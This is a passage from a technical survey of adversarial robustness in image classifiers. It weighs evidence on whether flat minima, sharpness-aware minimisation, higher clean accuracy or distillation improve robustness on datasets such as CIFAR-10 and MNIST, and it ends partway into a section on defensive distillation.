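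The example depends on measuring perturbations by their largest coordinate. If the attacker's budget limited the Euclidean length instead, A and B would be equally robust, since both have a distance of 1 to the decision boundary. The theory below uses Euclidean distance, but the raw Hessian can be misleading there too. For the input $(1, 0)$, the weights $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$ give the same margin and the same Hessian, while the Euclidean distances to the boundary are 1 and 0.32. Multiplying the Hessian by the squared weight length would distinguish these two weight vectors, but not A and B.

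### Flatness of the robust loss

Adversarially trained networks provide the strongest evidence for a connection between flatness and robustness. Stutz and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training and measured how much weight noise raised the robust loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta + \nu,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y).$$

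They recomputed the attack for each set of perturbed weights, because an attack on the original weights would underestimate the loss. The noise in each layer could be up to half as large as the layer's own weights. Across the trained models, this measure correlated with the robust loss on test images (Pearson 0.85, rank correlation 0.87). Flatness worsened along with the test loss during robust overfitting. The Pearson correlation fell to 0.54 when they used the worst-case weight changes instead of random noise.

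The network's confidence may explain some of this correlation. The baseline's robust loss reached about 4 during overfitting, above the 2.3 that a uniform guess over ten classes would give. Stutz and colleagues point out that reducing the loss in this range mostly makes the network less confident in its wrong answers, with little effect on robust accuracy. When a network is less confident, its loss may also change less under weight noise, which would make it look flatter.

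Robust accuracy under AutoAttack shows a less clear pattern. The figures below are converted from the reported error rates at 8/255. Lower values in the second column mean a flatter robust loss.

| Change to adversarial training | Rise in robust loss under weight noise | Robust accuracy at the end | Robust accuracy with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.21 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
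| Additional unlabelled images | 0.32 | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that seeks wide valleys | 0.28 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| SiLU activation function | 1.71 | 40.0% | 46.3% |

Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum but was not the most robust, and with early stopping it did worse than the baseline. The SiLU network was sharper than the baseline but more robust. Flatness therefore correlates with robustness in this family of models but does not determine it. Most of the baseline's deficit at the end of training came from robust overfitting, which early stopping also prevents.

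Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is the most direct attempt to use the connection. Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2020, in *Revisiting Loss Landscape for Adversarial Robustness*, after observing that variants of adversarial training with a flatter robust loss had a smaller gap between robust training and test performance. AWP adds an attack on the weights to the attack on the images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta + \nu,\, x + \delta,\, y) \Big],$$

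with $\nu$ limited to a small fraction of each layer's weights. In the comparison by Stutz and colleagues, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training by 8.5 points, but by only one point when both methods used early stopping. Zhang, He and colleagues also found modest gains when they tested with a small Euclidean budget of 32/255. AWP raised robust accuracy from 79.5% to 80.1% for networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, at a cost of 2.5 points of clean accuracy. For networks trained against Euclidean attacks, it raised robust accuracy from 84.8% to 86.3% and clean accuracy by half a point.

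In these experiments, the inner attack makes the network robust on its training images, and flatness helps that robustness carry over to new images. The explanation is the same as in premise 2, with robust loss in place of clean loss. These results don't support the claim that a flat clean loss gives protection, and Stutz and colleagues state explicitly that flatness of the clean loss cannot be expected to correlate with robustness.

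### Sharpness-aware minimisation without adversarial examples

Experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) nevertheless show that flattening the clean loss can raise robust accuracy. SAM replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\nu\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \nu,\, x,\, y) \Big].$$

At each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. It does not change the images. SAM adds about one extra forward and backward pass to each step, whereas adversarial training with ten-step PGD adds about ten.

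*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) compared SAM with ordinary training on a variant of ResNet-18. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39.6% to 56.1%. At 2/255, robust accuracy was 15.6% with SAM and 8.9% without it, while a network adversarially trained at 8/255 reached 78.4%.

Zhang, He and colleagues later used AutoAttack, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation. Their CIFAR-10 results for a Euclidean budget of 32/255 are:

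| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Survival share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% | 0.34 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 95.4% | 43.6% | 0.46 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.2$ | 95.5% | 48.1% | 0.50 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% | 0.55 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 0.94 |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean at 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 0.95 |

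The survival share rises substantially, so better clean accuracy does not fully explain the gain in robust accuracy. Between $\rho = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.4$, clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points while robust accuracy rose by 3.7 points. This is evidence for the shortcut and against the view that flatness helps only through clean accuracy.

The budgets are very small, though. A perturbation of 8/255 per pixel can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR image, about 14 times the 32/255 (0.125) in this table. Wei and colleagues did not test SAM beyond 2/255 per pixel, where its advantage had shrunk from 16.5 points to 6.7. If the trend continued, little or none of that advantage would remain at 8/255.

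The size of the gain also varies with the set-up. On CIFAR-10, SAM increased robust accuracy by only 2.4 points for a wider residual network, from 39.6% to 42.0%, and by 2.9 points for DeiT, a vision transformer. The most striking comparison, 3.4% against 25.4% with SAM on CIFAR-100, uses a baseline trained with the Adam optimiser. Ordinary SGD reached 11.4% in the same experiment. The tables also give two different CIFAR-10 results for SAM with $\rho = 0.3$, 47.8% in one place and 57.8% in another.

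Both papers recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. Wei and colleagues' results weaken that case on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with a tiny Euclidean budget of 16/255 gave 94.5% clean accuracy, only 0.1 points below ordinary training and 0.2 below SAM with $\rho = 0.4$. Under PGD at 1/255, it reached 82.2% robust accuracy, compared with 56.1% for SAM. SAM still requires less computation and, with smaller $\rho$, has about one point higher clean accuracy. The trade-off favours SAM more on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 74.8% for the same kind of adversarial training.

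Both papers explain the effect with a simple model that resembles the two-classifier example. One robust feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, and $n$ weak features have a small average value $\eta$ in the direction of the label. With the weak features' weights fixed at 1, ordinary training gives the robust feature a weight of

$$w^* = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1 - p)}{2\eta}.$$

Adversarial training with budget $\epsilon$ replaces $\eta$ with $\eta - \epsilon$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the weight on the robust feature doubles. For SAM, both papers derive a weight of approximately $w^*(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2)$.

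The proof by Wei and colleagues supports the direction of this effect but not its size. It replaces a factor of $e^{-w^2/2n}$ with $e^{-w^2}$, and restoring the original factor gives $w^*(1 + \rho^2/3n)$. With a hundred weak features, the predicted increase is 200 times smaller. The model therefore does not explain gains as large as those in the experiments, and the reason for SAM's effect is still an open question.

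### What the theory guarantees

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* contains the most general argument that flatness leads to robustness. It matches every input perturbation of Euclidean length up to $\gamma$ with a weight perturbation of length at most

$$\max_{x} \frac{\sigma^{x}_{\max}}{\sigma^{\theta}_{\min}}\; \gamma.$$

Here $\sigma^{x}_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the network amplifies a small change to the input $x$, and $\sigma^{\theta}_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which changes to the weights move the output. If the loss is low everywhere in that ball of weights, it is also low for all the matched inputs. This condition may be very hard to satisfy, because when some direction in the output barely responds to the weights, $\sigma^{\theta}_{\min}$ is close to zero and the ball becomes very large.

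The ratio is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for both classifiers, and a shift of 0.2 in all 101 coordinates has a length of about 2. To meet the condition, a classifier's loss would have to stay low under all weight changes of length up to 1.42. The weight vectors have length 1, so some of these changes reverse the prediction. Neither classifier meets the condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee for A, even though A is robust to the shift.

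The later theorems in the same paper mostly run in the opposite direction, from data augmentation that covers a neighbourhood of each image to a flatter minimum. If training on nearby inputs produces flatness, then flatness and stability to input changes will appear together, but flatness obtained another way need not bring that stability.

Walter and colleagues derive a more explicit bound. They divide the network into a feature extractor and a final linear layer, and apply the matching argument to that layer. Let $\Lambda$ be the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the features can move per unit of input change. Let $r$ be a lower limit on the length of the feature vector, $k$ the number of classes and $m$ the number of features. For inputs of length at most 1,

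$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y) \;\le\; \frac{\Lambda^2 \kappa}{2r^2}\,\|\delta\|^2 + \frac{k m \Lambda^6}{24 r^3}\,\|\delta\|^3.$$

The first term shrinks as the final layer becomes flatter, but the second does not depend on flatness, so even a perfectly flat layer has only a limited safe radius.

Suppose that there are 10 classes and 512 features, that $r = 1$, and that the clean loss on the image is almost zero. The prediction is certain to stay correct if the loss rises by less than $\ln 2$, because the correct class then keeps more than half the probability. With $\kappa = 0$ and $\Lambda = 1$, the bound guarantees this up to a perturbation of length 0.15. At $\Lambda = 2$ the guarantee shrinks to 0.037, which is below the 6.3% of the image's length that an attacker can use at 8/255. Walter and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, and a network may be safer than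 it indicates. The feature extractor's sensitivity to the input limits the guarantee here, and flatness of the last layer does not determine that sensitivity.

The bound also requires weights that minimise the loss on the particular image, because it leaves out the first-order term of the loss. Training usually minimises the average loss over many images, and the gradients for individual images can still be large when they cancel out in the average.

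The two theories disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both prove that flatness protects a neighbourhood of an input, whose size depends on how the network responds to input changes. *A Flat Minima Perspective* presents this as a general equivalence between stability in weight space and stability in input space, while Walter and colleagues conclude that the protection is only local. Their conclusion fits the small perturbation budgets at which SAM helps.

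### Adversarial examples in flat regions

Walter and colleagues also show how flatness can increase without any gain in robust accuracy. For the cross-entropy loss, the relative sharpness of the final layer on one image is

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\, \|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_{j} \hat{y}_j\,(1 - \hat{y}_j),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector and $\hat{y}_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. The sum approaches zero as the network becomes certain, whether its answer is right or wrong.

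They tested this by multiplying the final layer's weights by constants between 0.25 and 50, without retraining. Larger constants made the network more confident and its loss flatter. Under a weak Euclidean attack, the loss of a strongly scaled network stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose sharply. Croce and Hein used the same rescaling to explain gradient masking. It leaves every prediction unchanged, so the same perturbed images fool every version of the network. A defence could therefore look flatter by this measure, and resist PGD better, without being any more robust.

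An earlier paper, *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), tracked relative sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. Across four architectures on CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell almost to zero while the loss continued to climb. The peak corresponds to the decision boundary, where the network's prediction is least certain. Beyond it, the prediction is wrong but has high confidence, and the loss is so flat in the weights that small weight changes would not correct the mistake. Low sharpness at a single input therefore indicates that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct.

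Walter and colleagues adversarially trained networks with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and found that they were sharper near the data than ordinary networks. Under a 20-step attack at 12/255, the networks trained with the largest budgets stayed in sharp regions, but a 50-step attack at 24/255 led to flat regions again. Stutz and colleagues found that more robust networks are flatter, which appears to contradict this result, but the measurements differ. Stutz and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with one another and added noise to all layers under attack. Walter and colleagues measured the curvature of the last layer, which is higher for less confident predictions.

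The formula for $\kappa$ also raises a problem for Zhang and colleagues' explanation of mutual learning, which attributes the flat minima in their noise test to high-entropy predictions. The sum in the formula grows as a network spreads its probability. It is 0.095 for a prediction of 95% and 5%, and about four times as much, 0.375, for 75% and 25%. A network with higher-entropy predictions will therefore have a sharper last layer unless its weights or features are smaller. Any flattening from mutual learning must then come from smaller weights or features, or from the earlier layers, so the entropy of the predictions cannot explain it alone.

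## Whether better clean accuracy brings better robust accuracy

A flat clean loss seems to protect a network only against very small perturbations. Mutual learning raises clean accuracy, so it could still help against larger perturbations if premise 3 holds. Premise 3 is the causal claim that a change to training that makes a network more accurate on clean images should also make it more accurate under attack.

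Much of the evidence comes from comparing finished networks. These comparisons can't settle whether better clean accuracy brings better robust accuracy, because differences in architecture might explain both, whether the networks were trained ordinarily or adversarially. A direct test has to change one thing, check that clean accuracy rises, and then measure robust accuracy. The few such tests give mixed results for adversarially trained networks. In ordinary networks, better clean accuracy brings almost no robust accuracy, because an attack of the usual size makes almost all of their correct answers wrong.

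### The arithmetic of a clean gain

Robust accuracy is clean accuracy times the survival share, so a small fall in the share can cancel a gain in clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a survival share of 0.588 under 100-step PGD. If a new method raised clean accuracy by two percentage points but lowered the share to 0.574, robust accuracy would not change.

Robust accuracy is likely to rise by less than clean accuracy. Images that a network has only just learned to classify correctly probably lie close to its decision boundary, where a small perturbation is enough to make the network misclassify them again. If none of them withstood the attack and nothing else changed, a two-point gain in clean accuracy would bring no gain in robust accuracy.

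The same bookkeeping works with errors. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the network gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary. It equals clean accuracy × (1 − survival share). The ResNet-18 above has a robust error of 50.5%, made up of 15.8% natural error and 34.7% boundary error. A method improves robust accuracy exactly when it lowers the natural error by more than it raises the boundary error.

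Zhang, Xing and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second compares the network's prediction on a perturbed image with its own prediction on the original, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data and needs no label. A larger $1/\lambda$ puts more weight on the boundary error. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten settings and attacked it with 20-step PGD at 0.031, which is about 8/255. Four of the settings show the pattern:

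| $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Survival share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% | 0.62 |

The two accuracies move in opposite directions throughout. The first 4.3-point drop in clean accuracy comes with an 18-point gain in robust accuracy, but the next 5.3-point drop comes with a gain of only six points. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7% over the same settings, while clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point.

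This is a trade-off within one method, and a better method can still improve both clean and robust accuracy. With $1/\lambda = 1$ and a larger network, TRADES reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues.

### A data model in which accuracy costs robustness

The best-known theoretical argument against premise 3 comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a classification task in which high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy for every possible classifier. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

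$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

The first feature is reliable but imperfect. Each of the other $d$ features is mostly noise, with a slight lean towards the label. (The explanations of SAM's effect on robustness use nearly the same model.)

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses only this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean to −0.03, and the classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. The first feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly affects it.

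The theorem generalises this to all classifiers. If clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$ and the budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

This happens because the attack makes most positive inputs look identical to certain clean negative inputs. The first feature is correct for 95% of positive inputs. After the attack, it still points to "positive", but the weak features point to "negative". Clean negative inputs show the same combination when their first feature is wrong, which is the case for 5% of them. A classifier that makes 1% errors on negative inputs must answer "negative" for at least 80% of that 5%. It then also answers "negative" for at least 80% of the attacked positive inputs with this combination, so it classifies at most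 20% of the 95% correctly, or 19% of positive inputs.

The bound applies however much training data there is, but it has no effect below 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that reads only the first feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy, and a poor classifier could improve both accuracies until it reached that point. Beyond it, each further point of clean accuracy lowers the bound on robust accuracy by 19 points. In this model, premise 3 can therefore be true for weak classifiers but false for strong ones.

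Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$, a linear soft-margin support vector machine that minimises the ordinary loss has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. If it minimises the robust loss instead, both accuracies equal $p$.

### Non-robust features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the equivalent of the weak features in photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of ±1, it is useful if

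$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0,$$

and robustly useful if the same average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation of each image. A useful non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. In the example above, a weak feature scores 0.03 without the attack and −0.03 with it, while the first feature goes from 0.90 to 0.84.

Their main experiment tests whether such features alone can teach a network anything:

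1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class at random, say "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the image as a cat.
3. Label the image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on a full set of such images, then test it on unmodified images with their true labels.

The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original images. In a harsher version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled cats. A network that relied on what people see would then call real dogs cats at test time, but the network still reached 43.7%. On a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the accuracies in the two versions were 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help to identify the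 class.

The random version may slightly overstate the result, because traces of robust features can also leak into the new labels. The harsher version does not have this problem, since any leakage there would lower test accuracy.

A complementary experiment used an adversarially trained network to build a training set that keeps mainly the features that network relies on. Ordinary training on those images then made a new network substantially robust. This is good evidence that robustness depends on the features in the data as well as the training method.

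*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features directly and come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, because a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone if they were as useful as natural ones. Neither objection removes the difficulty for premise 3, since an ordinary loss rewards any feature that predicts the label. A clean gain may therefore come from robust features, non-robust ones or both, and the survival share will vary accordingly. Ilyas and colleagues also expect separately trained networks to learn similar non-robust features. If so, two peers in mutual learning would mostly make similar predictions from those features, and matching each other's predictions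 would not push either network to drop them.

### Whether the conflict is inevitable

Several papers dispute that accuracy and robustness must conflict. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) objects that the attack in the model of Tsipras and colleagues can change an input's true label. With the numbers above, the first feature of a typical attacked positive input favours "positive" by 19 to 1, but the weak features favour "negative" by about $e^{18}$, or 66 million, to 1. Even an observer who knew the distribution perfectly would answer "negative". By contrast, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a change of 8/255.

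The objection also applies to a toy example from Zhang, Xing and colleagues, in which the labels alternate in stripes as wide as the perturbation budget. The perfect classifier has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural and robust error of 50% each. But the attacker succeeds against the perfect classifier by moving inputs into stripes where a different answer is correct.

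In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart image classes are. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. For SVHN, the distance is 0.094 after removing three faulty examples. They then proved that if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can have both 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against perturbations smaller than $r$. This classifier chooses the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. A clean image has distance 0 to its own class and at least $2r$ to any other, and a perturbation smaller than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so the correct class stays closest. They conclude that the trade-off between clean and robust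 accuracy comes from current training methods.

The proof is sound, but the measurement supports less than it seems to. In $\ell_\infty$ distance, two CIFAR pictures count as far apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs a lot. Samples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, two inputs with opposite labels will almost always differ by more than 1 in at least one feature, while the attacker's budget is only 0.06. Yet the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues rules out a robust and highly accurate classifier for that distribution. The results differ because the perfect classifier in the proof depends on every possible member of each class, not just a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions and that they measured only particular datasets.

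Realistic images occupy only a thin part of the space of all pixel combinations, called the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues distinguish mistakes on adversarial examples that leave this manifold from mistakes on those that stay on it. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing them, so they knew exactly which images the process could produce. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold in an almost perpendicular direction. The researchers could also make adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, by changing the rotation or shear instead of the pixels. The result is still a valid letter with the same true label, so misreading it is a generalisation error, which better generalisation should make less common.

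They report that networks that generalised better because they had more training data were no less robust to ordinary adversarial examples. They measure robustness by the fraction of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds, which is one minus the survival share. A constant survival share favours premise 3, unless it is close to zero. Clean images also contain little information about directions that leave the manifold, so there is no obvious reason for the share to rise when a network learns more from them.

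Another possible explanation for the conflict is a shortage of data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) studies a simple regression problem in which ordinary training fits a line but a robust solution is shaped like a staircase. The staircase takes more examples to learn, so the robust solution has a larger error on clean data when examples are few, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows. Tsipras and colleagues observed a different pattern in image classifiers, where adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy with small training sets, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with larger ones. Both effects may exist, since adversarial training can act as data augmentation when examples are scarce and can also require a more complicated solution. More data should remove a conflict caused by too few examples, but not one caused by features that are truly predictive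 but fragile.

Premise 3 does not depend on who is right about inevitability. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss produces one that is accurate and fragile. So even when a robust and accurate classifier exists, ordinary training may not find it, and a more accurate network may be no closer to it.

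### Comparisons between finished networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ordinary ImageNet networks. For each network they looked for the smallest perturbation that would turn a correctly classified image into a randomly chosen class. They fitted the average size of this perturbation to the classification error and obtained, for $\ell_\infty$ distance,

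$$\text{distortion} = \big[2.9 \ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) + 6.2\big] \times 10^{-2}.$$

The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet, an early network with 56.9% accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate of the group at 82.7%. The lower value means NASNet is much easier to fool, and the researchers conclude that better test accuracy generally reduces robustness.

That conclusion is stronger than the fit supports. The fit includes only the six networks on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other network beats on both accuracy and robustness. Such a frontier slopes downwards by definition, even if the two properties are unrelated. The other networks weaken the pattern. One small MobileNet is only two points more accurate than AlexNet but is among the least robust of all 18. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust, and the deeper ResNets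 were also more accurate. Architecture clearly matters a great deal, so it is hard to attribute the differences in robustness to accuracy. The robustness measure also leaves out misclassified images, so it measures how easily correct answers can be changed, not robust accuracy.

Clean and robust accuracy were almost uncorrelated among seven adversarially trained models that Yang and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10. They trained the models with standard adversarial training, TRADES or a weighted sum of the clean and robust losses. Clean accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 85.6% and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 39.6% to 48.6%, with a correlation of about 0.1. This figure is very uncertain because there are so few models in such a narrow range. Among the models trained with the weighted sum, more weight on the robust loss raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by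 1.2. The correlation will therefore tend to be negative across many settings of one method, but may well be positive across successively better methods.

### Changes to training that raise clean accuracy

Yang and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment that premise 3 requires. They added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training, and changed nothing else in each method. Dropout is a standard way to improve generalisation and does not involve an attacker. Clean accuracy rose in every row of the table below, where TRADES appears with its weight $1/\lambda$.

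| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Survival share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.8% → 93.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0 → 0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5% → 85.2% | 43.5% → 43.1% | 0.52 → 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, clean plus robust loss | 83.9% → 85.5% | 41.8% → 40.2% | 0.50 → 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (3) | 85.6% → 86.4% | 46.6% → 49.0% | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (6) | 84.5% → 84.7% | 48.6% → 52.3% | 0.58 → 0.62 |
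| SVHN, ordinary | 95.9% → 96.7% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.7% → 93.1% | 54.2% → 57.9% | 0.59 → 0.62 |
| SVHN, clean plus robust loss | 92.4% → 95.2% | 51.4% → 55.2% | 0.56 → 0.58 |
| SVHN, TRADES (3) | 91.9% → 94.1% | 54.4% → 62.4% | 0.59 → 0.66 |

For the ordinary networks, the gain in clean accuracy did not improve robust accuracy. This case is the closest to mutual learning as Zhang and colleagues originally proposed it, because they also trained only on clean images. At much smaller attack budgets, the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack is well above zero, which is why SAM could improve both clean and robust accuracy.

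The adversarially trained networks did better, but the size of the clean gain did not predict the effect on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the two largest clean gains (1.7 and 1.6 points) came with small robust losses, and the smallest (0.2 points) came with the largest robust gain, 3.7 points. Something other than clean accuracy must have driven these results, plausibly robust overfitting. For TRADES with a weight of 6, the gap between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images was 43 points without dropout and 26 points with it. Early stopping might have produced much of the same improvement. The ten-step attack is also fairly weak, so differences of a point or less mean little.

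A larger network can also improve both accuracies. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, Yang and colleagues trained a small and a large network in the ordinary way. Clean accuracy was 99.2% for the small network and 99.5% for the large one, while robust accuracy was 59.8% and 86.0%. With adversarial training, the differences were only 0.2 points in clean accuracy and 0.8 points in robust accuracy. MNIST is unusually easy, so the result for ordinary training may not carry over to photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, where an ordinarily trained network has zero robust accuracy.

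Additional data most consistently improves clean and robust accuracy together. In robust self-training, an ordinary network trained on labelled images predicts labels for unlabelled ones, and a second network then trains adversarially on both sets. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) applied this to CIFAR-10 with extra pictures from a large web collection. It improved both clean and robust accuracy over standard adversarial training for every size of labelled training set. The same paper proves that, in linear regression, robust self-training achieves the best possible robust error without increasing the clean error. The extra images help because the second network is trained to match the accurate first network on many more inputs while keeping its predictions stable around each of them.

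However, the second network trains adversarially on the new images, so this experiment shows that more data helps adversarial training improve both clean and robust accuracy. The higher clean accuracy need not be the cause of the robust gain. The same limitation applies to the gain from unlabelled images in Stutz and colleagues' later comparison of adversarial training methods.

Little of the progress in robustness among public CIFAR-10 defences depends on clean accuracy. Between the model of Mądry and colleagues and the most robust one in Bunzel's count of RobustBench, clean accuracy rose by 6.3 points and robust accuracy by 28.3, even though the newer model faced a stronger attack. Nearly all of the improvement came from a rise in the survival share (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy) from 0.54 to 0.80. At the old share, the extra clean accuracy would have added only 3.4 points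 of robust accuracy.

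## What distillation on clean images transfers

Dropout resembles mutual learning only in that it raises clean accuracy. Distillation on clean images is a closer test of the argument because the student learns from another network's predictions, as peers do in mutual learning, and never sees an adversarial example. A student distilled from a clean-trained teacher has no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. A robust teacher can pass on some robustness, but the amount varies greatly between teacher-student pairs, and the most accurate students are often the least robust.

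### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They expected soft labels to improve generalisation beyond the training set, and therefore to make networks more resilient to perturbations. Their method, defensive distillation, has four steps:

1. Train a network on the true labels with a softmax temperature $T$ well above 1.
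2. Record its predicted probabilities for the training images at the same temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on these soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

The test used a targeted attack, which tries to make the network predict one particular wrong class. The attack changes a few input values, at most 112, by a large amount.

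| Training temperature | Attack success on MNIST | Attack success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.1% |

Clean accuracy barely changed. At $T = 20$ it fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

Papernot and colleagues attributed the result to a smoother network. If the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input, and they expected the weights to preserve this smoothness when the temperature returned to 1. They also measured the gradients that the attack follows. At $T = 100$, the mean gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Gradients that small are below the normal range of the 32-bit arithmetic they used, and now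 look like a clear sign of gradient masking.

### How a high temperature hides adversarial examples

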